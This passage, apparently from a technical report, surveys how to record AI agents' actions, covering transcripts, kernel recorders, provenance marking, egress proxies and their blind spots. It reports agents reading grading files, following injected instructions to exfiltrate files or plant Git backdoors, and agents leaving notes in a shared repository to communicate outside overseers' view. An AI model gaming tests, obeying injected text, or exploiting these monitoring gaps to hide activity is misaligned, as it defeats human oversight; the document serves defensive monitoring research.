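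The agent wrote the lookup program inside the tool call, so the transcript contains its code, and a reader can tell that it contacts Crossref. The helper script was already on disk, so the transcript contains only its path. A harness can record the missing code by saving a copy of each script before running it. The copy would show what the script could do, but not which branches it took, what other programs it started or what it downloaded and ran.

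Background processes make the problem worse. If a command starts a server and returns immediately, the harness logs a call that took a fraction of a second. The server may then run for hours, and the transcript won't record anything it does unless the agent checks on it.

A script could report its own spans to the same collector, but a malicious script would not, and even a cooperative one needs some setup. Claude Code, for example, does not pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so a developer has to supply the collector's address in the command.

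### Other things transcripts omit

Truncated output is the most common omission, and its significance depends on whether the model also received the shortened text. In the bibliography run, the agent's first command printed the skill's instructions and the whole bibliography, and the output came back truncated. The agent responded by listing only the titles in its next step. The model had received the same shortened text as the investigator, so the transcript accurately recorded the model's input.

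If a logging system cuts text after the model has read it, the record may lack a line the model acted on. According to InfoQ, Cloudflare says its traces are not a complete or lossless record and that long messages, reasoning and tool results may be truncated. Pydantic's *Ingest limits* says the company's log store shrinks records over 10 MB and lists which values it cut, but shortens certain fixed-length fields, such as span names, without notice.

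Limits on the number of events can do more damage. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* describes a development sandbox that keeps at most 2,000 events per run. By default, each line the agent's code prints counts as an event. If the code printed 2,000 lines early on, the trace would omit every later model call and error. The sandbox adds a final event recording that it reached the limit, so a reader knows that events are missing but not which ones.

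Long runs also lose material through compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context, and when a run approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary. If the harness saves only the current context, the original messages are lost. If it saves the originals but not the summary, an investigator may assume that the model still had an instruction in its context when the summary had left it out. The harness should save both and log when it made the replacement.

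Bühler and colleagues point out that when an agent's reasoning is encrypted, the readable transcript contains only its actions. Even when the agent provides a readable summary of its reasoning, as Codex does, an investigator cannot check it against the full text without the provider's cooperation.

Times can also be missing or wrong. If a harness logs only when a turn began and ended, the log doesn't show when each action within it happened. Even start and end times for every call would not show when the script made its download during the eight-second test run. On Cloudflare's platform, some spans show a duration of 0 ms even though the operation took longer. Cloudflare's *Known limitations* explains that the clock does not advance until the program reads or sends data, which defends against attacks that use precise timing to extract secrets.

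Bühler and colleagues argue that a transcript holds only what the agent reports, and is therefore evidence only as far as the agent cooperates. That is true of the reasoning and the final answer, which the model writes. The claim is too strong for tool calls when the harness runs outside the sandbox, because the harness logs each call whether or not the model mentions it. The harness also records each call's output accurately, but an agent that wrote the test script could have made the script print "12 passed" without running a test. If the harness keeps its log inside the sandbox, under the same account as the agent's commands, those commands may be able to delete or falsify entries.

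### File watchers that poll

A builder can find out which files a script changed by using a file watcher instead of installing a system-level sensor. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can notify the watcher of each change. Where it cannot, the watcher polls by listing the files at regular intervals and comparing each list with the previous one.

TanStack's *Observability (Advanced)* describes a file watcher that uses the operating system's notifications when the agent runs as a local process, and falls back to polling with the `find` command in Docker containers and in other sandboxes that only let the harness execute commands. The developer's code is the same either way, so someone who tests the watcher locally and then moves the agent into a container may not realise that it now misses short-lived files.

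How many it misses depends on the interval. Suppose the watcher polls every 2 seconds and a script creates a temporary file that exists for 0.2 seconds. These numbers are illustrative and are not TanStack's settings. The watcher detects the file only if a poll falls within its lifetime, so the script must have created it in the last 0.2 seconds before a poll. If the script starts at a random moment, the probability is

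0.2 s ÷ 2 s = 0.1, or 10%.

In general, the chance that the watcher detects a file is the file's lifetime divided by the polling interval, up to 100%. Polling every half second would raise the chance to 40% for a file that lasts 0.2 seconds, but the watcher would have to list all the files four times as often. Because the watcher reliably finds files that stay but misses most of those that a script deletes immediately, its log can look complete when it isn't.

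Polling also merges events. If a script changes a file three times between two polls, the watcher can report at most one change, and it cannot identify which process made the change. TanStack lets developers request a diff between a file's current content and its content at the start of the session. This is useful for reviewing an agent's edits but does not recover the versions in between.

Some gaps have causes other than polling. By default, TanStack's low-level watcher skips the folder where Git keeps a project's history and settings, and the folder for installed JavaScript packages. For files that Git is set to ignore, which often hold passwords, it reports the change but not the content. It also reports only when files are created, changed or deleted, so in the helper-script example it would have reported nothing about the private key, which the script only read.

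### Why transcripts are still worth keeping

Despite these omissions, a transcript is the first record a builder should set up. It takes little work, because the harness already has the text and only needs to save it. It requires no access to the kernel or the host, so it works even in a rented sandbox. A person can also read it without special training, whereas a few minutes of system calls can fill thousands of lines that need software to interpret.

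The transcript is the only record a builder can collect that contains the agent's stated reasons. These may not be its real reasons, but an investigator can use them to decide what to check. Bühler and colleagues built their system to avoid depending on transcripts, but their reviewers still looked at the transcript when they could not tell from the system records what an agent had intended.

In the bibliography run, the agent passed all nine tests, and the system records show the commands it ran and the sites it contacted. From the transcript, the reviewers also learned that it had searched Crossref by title and not by DOI, the unique identifier that the skill told it to check. When Crossref returned no clear match for three of the references and the web searches failed, the agent judged those references fabricated, partly because their identifiers looked odd. The answer was correct, but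 a developer who knew how the agent reached it would have good reason not to trust the method on another bibliography.

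## Recording system events and matching them to the agent's decisions

A recorder in the operating system can fill in what a transcript omits by listing every program a script starts, every file it opens and every address it contacts. The list doesn't show why these events happened, so an observer still has to match them to the decision that caused them. Engineers have recorded system events for decades, but matching them to a model's decisions is new and much less tested.

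### How Linux audit and eBPF record events

Linux has a built-in audit system. An administrator writes rules that tell the kernel which system calls to record, and a background program called auditd saves the events to disk. According to Ubuntu's manual for the `auditctl` command, the kernel checks its system-call rules when a call finishes, so the event can include the result as well as the request. For the test script, a simplified extract might look like this, with invented values:

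```
10:14:03.310  execve   process 4107, parent 4102   python3 check.py         success
10:14:03.482  openat   process 4107                settings.toml, read      success
10:14:04.015  connect  process 4107                203.0.113.20, port 443   success
10:14:11.460  openat   process 4107                results.json, write      success
```

Linux audit rules are easy to get slightly wrong. Each rule names particular system calls, and Linux has several that open a file, so a rule that names only one misses the others. The same call can also have different numbers in 32-bit and 64-bit programs, so the manual page *audit.rules(7)* recommends a separate rule for each type of program.

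SUSE's documentation describes audit as a way to trace each process to the user who started it. This is useful for attribution only if the agent has its own account. If a developer starts the agent from their own session, it has the developer's login ID. If a system service starts the agent, nobody has logged in, so the login ID is unset and appears in raw logs as 4294967295. Many published rule sets skip events with an unset ID to reduce noise, so an operator who uses one could record nothing from the agent.

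eBPF recorders can keep their own state in the kernel and discard unwanted events before these reach the disk. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe how this works in Argus, their system for recording and blocking agents' actions. When a program opens a file, the path is available at the start of the call. The descriptor, the number the program uses for the open file from then on, exists only at the end. Argus therefore records both moments and joins them. It also keeps a table of each process's descriptors, because many operations do not name a file. If the agent runs `./run_tests.sh > log.txt`, the shell opens the log and hands the descriptor to the script, which never mentions the name `log.txt`.

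Falco compares a stream of system events with a set of rules and raises an alert when an event matches a rule. It normally outputs only the matches, so an investigator who later needs a full list of events will also want a separate recorder.

Audit and eBPF record each event as it happens. Some tools instead poll the list of running processes, which also works on Windows and macOS. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested a polling collector on a process that lived for about 16 milliseconds. The collector caught it in 18 of 30 runs with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 with a snapshot every 500 milliseconds. Polling also lengthened three workloads, all heavy in file operations and new processes, by between 62% and 409%, although the highest figure comes from a job that normally took less than a tenth of a second. On Linux there is little reason to poll if the operator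 has the privileges for an event-based recorder.

### Filtering by process tree

A computer produces far more system events than anyone wants to keep, and most of them have nothing to do with the agent. Filtering them by program name does not work well. Zheng and colleagues point out that a rule to record only `git` commands fails as soon as the agent does the same job with `curl` and a shell.

Process lineage is a better filter. Every Linux process has a parent that started it, so the agent's harness and everything it starts form a tree. Argus keeps a list of process numbers in the kernel, beginning with the agent's main process and any children it already has. When a process on the list starts another, Argus adds the new process before its first instruction runs. It removes processes when they exit. Each recording program first checks whether the current process is on the list and stops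 if it isn't, which barely slows the rest of the machine.

Recorders usually also drop some of the agent's own events. Argus discards routine reads of system libraries. Bühler and colleagues leave out calls that manage memory or read the clock. They also leave out frequent calls on files that are already open, because the log already has the call that opened each file. The log then shows that a program opened a file for writing, but not how often it wrote.

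The tree omits work that the agent hands to a process outside it. If the agent asks the Docker service to start a container, the container's processes descend from the service. The tree also omits the scheduled job that Bao and colleagues describe. Separate agents that communicate through sockets or message queues each have their own tree, and Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that Argus cannot connect them. In a microVM that serves a single run, an operator can avoid much of this problem by recording every process in the guest, including the scheduler.

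### What the events leave out

System events rarely include content. A file-open event gives the path and whether the program asked to read or write, but not which bytes it read. If a program opens a private key and then contacts an unknown host, it is reasonable to suspect that it uploaded the key, but Wong and Chen caution that the two events do not prove it.

A connection event gives a numerical address, and many websites can share one address. Bühler and colleagues used Zeek, a program that analyses network traffic, to find the host names.

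The events do not show the agent's purpose either, as the first section explained. An observer can look only for actions that are wrong whatever the reason, or compare what the agent did across several runs, as AgentSpy does. AgentSight instead captures the model's messages and tries to link each event to one of them.

### AgentSpy: rules and comparisons

AgentSpy starts every run in a fresh Firecracker microVM. It reuses the Ubuntu Linux disk image unchanged, so all runs of a task begin from the same state. Configuration files specify the environment, the agent's settings and what to record. Bühler and colleagues used Codex as the agent throughout.

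AgentSpy uses different recorders for its two analyses. To compare runs, it collects system calls with Linux audit, converts them into a structured format with the laurel plug-in, and logs network traffic with Zeek. To look for attacks, it uses only Falco, with custom rules.

#### Rules over single system calls

The rules cover four kinds of action: reading credentials, changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace, gaining privileges or running programs from untrusted places, and contacting hosts that are not on an allow list. Each rule tests one system call. For example, one raises an alert when a process opens any file other than a public key in an `.ssh` folder. The alert includes the process's name, command line and working directory, so a reviewer can see what triggered it. In the helper-script example from the previous section, reading the key file and contacting the outside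 host would each trigger an alert.

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five cases from Skill-Inject, a collection of tasks whose skills contain malicious instructions. The cases covered data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. The researchers ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction. The rules detected 14 of these attacks and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs where the agent carried out no attack.

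All four misses were backdoors. The script added an attacker's server to the project's Git settings as a place to send code. The change stayed inside the workspace, and the agent never sent anything to the server, so it caused no network traffic and broke no rule. The change would have become harmful only later, when somebody pushed code to that server. A rule against adding Git servers would catch it, but adding one is a normal part of many tasks, so the rule would have to apply only to tasks that don't need a new server.

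None of the 32 runs produced a false alarm, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the runs were independent, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The runs also covered only five tasks, for which the allow list needed just the model provider. An agent that installs packages or reads documentation online would need a longer list, and contacting any legitimate host the operator forgot to include would trigger an alert.

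Bühler and colleagues assume that the host's operating system and the agent's own software are benign, and that the attacker can only write or alter a skill, so their results do not cover a compromised harness or host. Their recorder runs in the same guest as the agent, but they did not test an agent that tries to interfere with it.

#### Summaries of commands, files and hosts

Rules can only detect behaviour that somebody thought to forbid. To help developers find other behaviour, AgentSpy summarises each run as a list of the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. A developer can then compare several runs of the same task and look at whatever appears in only one of them.

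AgentSpy also calculates a similarity score. For each type of resource, it divides every count by the total for that type, which gives each resource *r* a proportion *p*(*r*). The similarity of runs *a* and *b* is then

similarity = Σ min(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*ᵦ(*r*)) ÷ Σ max(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*ᵦ(*r*)),

where both sums include every resource that appears in either run. The score is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the runs have nothing in common. AgentSpy averages the scores for commands, files and hosts, and for a set of runs it averages over all pairs.

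Two runs of the bibliography task show the calculation for hosts:

| Host | Run 1 | Run 2 | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 145 | 125 | 125 | 145 |
| OpenAlex | 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Semantic Scholar | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 175 | 175 | 155 | 195 |

Both runs made 175 connections, so the totals cancel and the similarity is 155 ÷ 195, or 0.79. A third run also used two search engines and dblp, a database of computer science papers, and its similarity to the first run was 0.67.

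Because the score uses proportions, a run with ten times as many requests to the same hosts would still get a 1. Rare events also hardly affect it. If a run repeated the first one exactly and added a single connection to an unknown server, the score for hosts would be 0.99. A developer should therefore also read the list of differences, since the score could miss a single upload.

To test the score, Bühler and colleagues had the agent attempt 77 tasks from the public collection SkillsBench, three times each with three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Nobody knows how similar two runs ought to be, so they checked whether the score was higher for runs of the same task. Three runs of one task should be more alike than a set of three in which one or two runs come from another task, and this was true in 92.2% of comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average similarity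 was 0.60 for runs of the same task and 0.30 for mixed sets.

This was a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the one whose skills differed most from the first. It shows that the score reflects what the agent was working on. The test did not check whether the score can distinguish one misbehaving run from other runs of the same task.

The manual review is more informative, and it produced the 18% and 7% figures in the first section. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two reviewers read the summaries for these and flagged 16 (18%) for unrelated activity. In 6 of the 16 (7% of the 88), all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent had read the grading files. The reviewers also flagged 15 combinations (17%) in which the agent reached its result without the guidance the developers had supplied. They disagreed on only two of the 88.

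The reviewers flagged a combination if any one of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs may be lower than these percentages. They also defined the categories broadly. A web search during the bibliography task counted as unrelated activity, though many users would be happy with it. An agent could count as working without guidance if it read a skill's main instructions but ignored the supporting files. Reading the grading files is harder to excuse. The study compared the summaries with test results, so it does not show how much of this behaviour a careful reader of the transcripts would have found.

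AgentSpy's overhead is also uncertain. Monitoring made no significant difference to running time, but the test used ten runs per condition, which is enough to detect only a large effect. In one of the security tasks, the median time was 141 seconds with Falco and 107 without it, and even this difference was not statistically significant because running times for the same task vary so much.

### AgentSight: joining model traffic to kernel events

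AgentSight tries to recover the agent's reasons without help from the harness. The harness encrypts its messages to the model provider, usually with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions in the TLS library that send and receive data, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. Other eBPF programs record the kernel's events, and a separate program links these events to the copied text using process lineage, timing and matching text.

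For the test script, this could work as follows, with invented times:

1. The model's reply arrives with a request to run `./run_tests.sh`.
2. A shell starts with that command 40 milliseconds later. It descends from the harness, it falls within AgentSight's window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and its arguments match the text of the reply.
3. Python contacts the public server after another second. This is outside the window, and the address does not appear in the reply. But Python descends from the shell, so AgentSight can still connect the download to the model's request.

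Zheng and colleagues do not explain what AgentSight does when the signals conflict or report how many of its links were correct, so their claim that the signals together "definitively establish" what caused each event is too strong.

They measured an overhead of 3.4% when the agent explored a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, an average of 2.9%. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. The 4.9% is about one second in a 23-second task, which is well within the normal variation of an agent. Bao and colleagues later ran similar tasks five times each and measured 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight. The overhead is probably a few per cent, but neither set of measurements is much help in determining which tasks have a higher overhead.

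In the main security test, an agent had to download and build a program. The instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, few enough for a person to read. A second model reviewed these and correctly identified the run as an attack. The test covered only one run of one attack, with no harmless runs for comparison, so we cannot tell how often the method would raise a false alarm or whether merging would remove something important in another case.

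#### Practical limits

The software has changed a lot since the paper. According to the documentation for eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, capturing events with eBPF requires administrator rights. Without them, the live view falls back to process snapshots and session files that the agent's own software writes. An operator who overlooks this may think they have independent evidence when they are reading the agent's own log.

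Capturing the model's messages depends on finding the TLS functions. Claude Code and programs based on Node.js contain their own copy of the TLS library, so AgentSight has to locate the functions inside the program. It cannot capture the traffic of the code editor Cursor through eBPF. The same sensor must also be able to observe both the harness and its commands, which it cannot do if the commands run inside a microVM and the harness runs outside.

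Recordings of TLS traffic are sensitive because they can contain complete prompts, replies and request headers, which often include access keys. An operator who controls the harness can get the same prompts from its transcript with less risk, so capturing TLS traffic makes most sense for agents whose software the operator cannot change or does not trust.

### When an event matches the wrong decision

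Timing is weak evidence of which request started a process when an agent does several things at once. Suppose two subagents share a harness. One requests `python3 main.py` in its folder, and 80 milliseconds later the other requests the same command in a different folder. Two Python processes start, and one of them deletes some files. Both processes descend from the harness, started within the matching time window for either request, and have the same arguments. An analyst cannot tell which subagent was responsible unless the recorder also saved each process's working directory.

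Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more harm than a missing one, because it attributes one agent's actions to another. ExecWeave therefore links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, within a window of at most three seconds by default. It also labels each link as an inference so that readers don't mistake it for an observation.

In tests with constructed events, this rule left ambiguous cases open as intended, while a rule that always chose the nearest process made false links. ExecWeave still made mistakes when the real process was missing from the records and one unrelated process happened to fit. Leaving ambiguous cases open therefore only works if the records are nearly complete, which is another reason to avoid polling. A much simpler rule, based only on the program's path, did just as well in these tests.

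A builder who controls the harness can avoid most of the guesswork. The harness starts each command, so it can log the new process's ID and start time alongside the tool call's identifier. The start time is needed because Linux reuses process IDs. An analyst can then follow that process and its descendants without relying on a time window.

Delayed actions are harder to match to the agent's decisions. If the agent schedules a job to run an hour later, the job falls outside any reasonable time window, and process lineage does not link it to the agent either. A longer window would include many unrelated events and still would not establish a connection. The only link may be a file that the agent wrote and the scheduler later read.

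### Agent-Warden: following processes and files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow such links by marking processes and files in the kernel. The agent's main process carries a mark from the start, and the mark then spreads by fixed rules:

- A new process inherits the mark from its parent.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark and keeps it if someone renames the file.
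- When a process reads from a marked file, the process receives the mark.
- When a marked process exits, Agent-Warden links it to its parent and updates the parent's mark.

Agent-Warden can record processes that last only a few milliseconds because it responds to kernel events when a process starts and ends. A detached process, which keeps running after the program that started it exits, retains its mark because the mark belongs to the process itself.

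In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain. The trace from Langfuse, a tool that logs what an application reports about itself, ended before the second script because that script wasn't set up to report to Langfuse. Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two kinds of processor, and the chain was complete in all 120 runs. In a stress test of 90 rounds, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% and system processor time by 0.6% to 3.7%.

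The 120 successes show that the mechanism works reliably in one prepared scenario, but they don't measure how often it would mark something by mistake. The rules suggest that this could happen often. If a backup program reads a file the agent wrote, the program is marked, and so is every file it writes afterwards, including copies of files the agent never touched. Cui and colleagues accept some of these mistakes because they would rather have a false connection than lose a real one, so an investigator should treat a mark as a lead to check.

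The marks cover ordinary files but not network connections or most other channels between programs. They also miss some ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping a file into memory. File marks are kept only in memory, so a restart erases them and a shortage of memory can too. A job that runs the next day may therefore have lost its link to the agent. When a parent exits before its child, the final link can point to a system process instead of the program that started the child.

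Agent-Warden links an event to an agent but doesn't show why the agent acted. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, adds this by giving each new prompt its own number and passing that number through processes, files and sockets. In one case study, an agent wrote an instruction into a file of standing guidance, and an agent in a later session read the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe traced the second agent's command back to the conversation in which the first agent had written the instruction. It increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues demonstrated it on two cases and say they have not measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

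### Whether a model should be the final judge

Once events are linked to prompts, someone still has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. AgentSight gives this decision to a second model. The main argument for this is that fixed rules cannot take the user's request into account. The backdoor that AgentSpy missed is an example. Adding a Git server is fine if the user asked for it but suspicious if the user asked for a spelling check. A model that has both the request and the event can make that distinction, even if nobody foresaw the attack.

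Bühler and colleagues object that models give inconsistent answers, miss details, and can be misled by text in the material they review. The last problem is serious for AgentSight because its records contain the same web pages and files that may have manipulated the first agent. Zheng and colleagues mention the cost and delay of a second model, but not how often its judgement is wrong.

Argus combines fixed checks with a model's judgment. It first derives a list of permitted files and hosts from the user's request, and the kernel checks the agent's operations against this list and the operator's standing permissions. Only sensitive operations that these checks cannot settle go to a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, which is instructed to treat any request for approval inside the records as a sign of attack. Argus allows such an operation only if the model approves it with a confidence of at least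 0.7.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 97.3% to 38.9%. With GLM-5.2, it fell from 56.8% to 36.9%. Argus did well when the events alone revealed the attack, as in credential theft, where at least 73% of attacks failed with each agent. It did much worse when the attack consisted of ordinary file reads and web requests, and detection depended more on the second model. Only 20% to 47% of these attacks failed with three of the four agents. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.7, refused nearly all of them without Argus's help.

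The second model was therefore least effective in the cases where its judgement mattered most. GPT-4.1 mini is small and old by current standards, and a stronger model might do considerably better, but Kashyap and colleagues tested no other. False alarms also depended on the agent's model. Argus raised none on the harmless tasks when the agent ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.7, but it raised them on 28% of those tasks when the agent ran on GLM-5.2, even though the second model was the same. An operator who changes the agent's model should measure the false-alarm rate again.

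On this evidence, a model is useful for sorting events that fixed rules can't classify, but operators shouldn't rely on its output alone. They can use fixed rules for actions that are never acceptable, have a model rank the rest, and send the highest-ranked cases to a person along with the original events.

### Comparing the three systems

| | AgentSpy | AgentSight | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
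| What it records | Programs, files, connections and other system calls; network traffic when comparing runs | Decrypted model traffic, programs, files, connections | Process starts and exits; reads, writes and renames of ordinary files |
| How it links events to decisions | It does not; reviewers consult the transcript when they need to | Lineage, a window of 100 to 500 ms, matching text, then a second model | It links events to the agent through marks, but not to a particular decision |
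| Delayed action by an unrelated process | May record it, but with no link to the agent | Misses the link | Keeps the link while the mark is in memory |
| Strongest test | 77 tasks with three models; 50 runs with and without attacks | Three case studies | One scenario, 120 runs |
| False alarms or false links | No false alarms in 32 runs without an attack | Not measured | Not measured |
| Added running time | No significant difference; only large effects detectable | 0.4% to 4.9% | 0.2% to 3.5% |

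The overheads were measured on different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. AgentSpy has by far the strongest evidence, since it is the only one of the three tested on many tasks and on harmless runs as well as attacks. But it is also designed to do the least, because a person has to link the recorded events to the agent's reasons. Only case studies support AgentSight, which is designed to do the most.

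When the builder controls the sandbox's harness, the best starting point is probably a recorder like AgentSpy's, a short list of rules, and a harness that logs the process ID of every command. This combination provides most of what AgentSight infers, with fewer assumptions. Marks like Agent-Warden's are worth adding when other programs use files the agent has written, particularly on a shared machine where work can continue after the agent has exited.

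## Recording network traffic and shared services

System events seldom show what a program sent over the network. An egress proxy can record more about the traffic, and it runs where the agent's commands normally can't change its log. But if the agent contacts an internal service that fetches files on its behalf, the proxy logs only the request to that service, so the operator also needs the service's own log.

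### What an egress proxy can log

For each connection, a proxy can log the time, the run, the program, the destination, whether it was allowed, and the number of bytes in each direction. The proxy identifies a run by its network address or credential, so each run needs its own. It can't identify the program from the traffic, so a component on the sandbox's side has to report it.

TLS encryption hides most other details from the proxy. When the test script downloads its sample data, Python requests a connection to the public server through the proxy. The proxy checks the server's name against its rules, opens the connection and passes encrypted bytes back and forth until one side closes it. The log contains the server's name, the duration and size, but not which file Python requested.

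Logs that record only the destination and byte count of each connection have a serious limitation on sites where anyone can open an account. If the operator allows `github.com`, downloading a library and pushing customer data to a stranger's repository both appear as connections to `github.com`. The byte counts might reveal a large upload, but a stolen password is too short to stand out.

| Item | Without decryption | With decryption |
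|---|---|---|
| Destination | Host name and port | Full web address |
| Decision | One per connection | One per request |
| Bytes | Total for the connection | Size of each request and reply |
| Type of request, such as a download or an upload | Not visible | Visible |
| Content | Not visible | Visible, whether or not the operator stores it |

A program can also send many requests over one connection, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt them records them all as a single entry.

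The log is complete only if traffic cannot bypass the proxy. Programs often get the proxy's address from an environment variable, which they can ignore, so the operator has to block every other route out of the sandbox, including direct DNS lookups.

### Whether to decrypt the traffic

To decrypt traffic, the proxy acts as a certificate authority, which issues the certificates that programs use to check that they have reached the right server. The operator configures the sandbox to trust this authority. When Python connects to a public server, the proxy presents a certificate it has just issued in that server's name, decrypts the request and logs it. It then sends the request to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

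The main benefit of decryption is that the log shows whether a request downloaded data from a site or uploaded data to it. Decryption also lets the proxy add passwords and access keys to requests, so the agent never holds them. In Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the Hermes agent's sandbox holds substitute tokens, which a proxy on the host swaps for the real keys. Someone who takes over the sandbox gets only the substitute tokens, which work only through that proxy.

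The same arrangement puts many secrets in one place. Someone who takes over the proxy could get the real keys for every service it handles. Every password and customer record the agent sends also passes through the proxy in readable form, and if the proxy logs the content of requests, the log will contain copies of them all. Even a log of web addresses needs some care, because an address can include an access token.

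Separate certificate authorities limit the damage from a leaked key. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), Cloudflare creates a new authority and private key for each sandbox and never shares the key between sandboxes. Someone with a leaked key could therefore impersonate websites only to the sandbox it came from.

Some programs stop working when a proxy decrypts their traffic. They may accept only a particular certificate, or have to identify themselves to the server with their own certificate. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes how to exempt such programs, and suggests also exempting sensitive websites to protect privacy.

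For most agent sandboxes, the case for decryption is stronger than the case against it. Privacy is less of a concern than on an employee's computer because people don't usually browse from a sandbox, but the objection applies in full when an agent works in someone's own email account. A sensible default is to decrypt traffic and log the type of request, the address without its query string (the part after the question mark), the result and the sizes, but not the content. The operator should keep the list of exemptions short, because the proxy can't show what an agent sends to an exempt destination.

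### What NVIDIA OpenShell records

NVIDIA OpenShell, a runtime for agent sandboxes, is a well-documented example of such a proxy. A supervisor program, separate from the agent's workload, runs the proxy and denies any connection that no policy allows. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* gives sample entries, shortened here:

```
04:04:32.118  ALLOWED  /usr/bin/curl(58) -> api.github.com:443   policy:github_api
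04:04:32.190  ALLOWED  GET https://api.github.com/zen            policy:github_api
04:04:32.690  DENIED   /usr/bin/curl(64) -> httpbin.org:443      no matching policy
```

The number in brackets is the process ID, which an investigator can match to system events. OpenShell can identify the program because its runtime handles outbound connections on the sandbox's side and passes them to the supervisor. The `GET` entry contains the full address because OpenShell decrypted the connection.

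NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell decrypts TLS by default, using a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. However, it applies no rules to individual requests unless the operator specifies a protocol for the destination. NVIDIA notes that an operator who only wants a record can turn on inspection and still allow every request. OpenShell relays traffic without inspecting it if the operator exempts the destination from decryption or if the traffic isn't HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web requests.

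The proxy is also hard to bypass. Under Docker and Podman, the agent's container has no network access and can communicate with the supervisor only through a local socket. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, preventing a bypass depends on a network plug-in that enforces the cluster's rules, so the operator should test this protection.

The log omits the sandbox's ID and the program's command line, which an investigator would want. The fuller records in NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* add both, but neither sample connection record includes a byte count. An operator who wants alerts on large uploads may have to get the sizes from a separate network monitor.

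**File access is also missing.** NVIDIA's web page *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call an agent makes?* (2026) describes logging only for network calls, although it gives OpenShell as the answer. For files, it describes how the kernel blocks access to paths outside the policy. The logging documentation confirms this, since its file-related events cover the setup of the restrictions and any paths that OpenShell had to skip. For the test script, OpenShell would record the connection to the public server but not that Python had opened the settings file.

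Recording file events requires adding a sensor. The sensor can't run among the agent's own processes, because OpenShell blocks them from making the system call that loads eBPF programs. In a virtual machine, the sensor has to run inside the guest but outside OpenShell's restrictions.

The same web page promises a record of every network call that leaves the sandbox, but the technical documentation describes collection as "best-effort". When the queue for log lines is full, the supervisor drops new lines to avoid delaying policy enforcement. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that the agent made no connection.

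OpenShell makes it easy to combine records. If the agent exports traces, the supervisor can add the sandbox's ID before passing them on, according to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*. OpenShell also gives each inspected web request its own identifier, which appears in the security log and in the reply to the program. The harness can save this identifier with the tool call, though NVIDIA warns that it is not proof of identity. NVIDIA does not describe sending the identifier to the destination, so it may not help an investigator search the destination's log.

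### Services that act on the agent's behalf

Many operators don't let a sandbox contact the internet directly. The agent instead installs software from a package mirror, an internal server that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. A cache or web fetcher does the same for other files. These services reduce the number of outside connections but split the record of each connection across systems.

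Suppose a run requests a package from the mirror, which doesn't have it yet. The sandbox's proxy logs an allowed request to an internal address. The mirror then downloads the package, and the public registry logs a request from the mirror. The registry's log doesn't identify the run, and the proxy's log doesn't include the mirror's request to the registry. Only the mirror can record both requests, and its operator must have configured it to do so.

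The mirror also caches packages. If another run requests the same package a minute later, the mirror sends its stored copy without contacting the registry. The registry's log then contains one download for two runs, and an investigator who works back from it will find only the first run.

### OpenAI's shared package repository

OpenAI's research environment in the first half of 2026 had this weakness, although its designers had considered attribution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The containers installed software from internal mirrors, including JFrog's Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted itself. Some workloads could also retrieve web pages through an internal service called WebCache.

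OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility" among the risks these controls were meant to address. But many workloads in separate containers shared the same Artifactory repository, account, and credential.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another in most of this work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from METR and Redwood Research, points out that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity. Agents could therefore notice which packages other agents were installing, even before any of them tried to communicate.

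On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file saved a note in the repository asking for it. Other agents found similar notes the next day and began to write their own. They did this with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting a vulnerability. OpenAI found that such exchanges often began with a note an agent had left for its own later use.

A single note would have looked normal in a network log, because a proxy would have recorded it as an allowed request to an internal address, as it would for any package. The repository's log could have shown that a file was saved, but not which workload saved it, because every workload that used the credential had the same account name.

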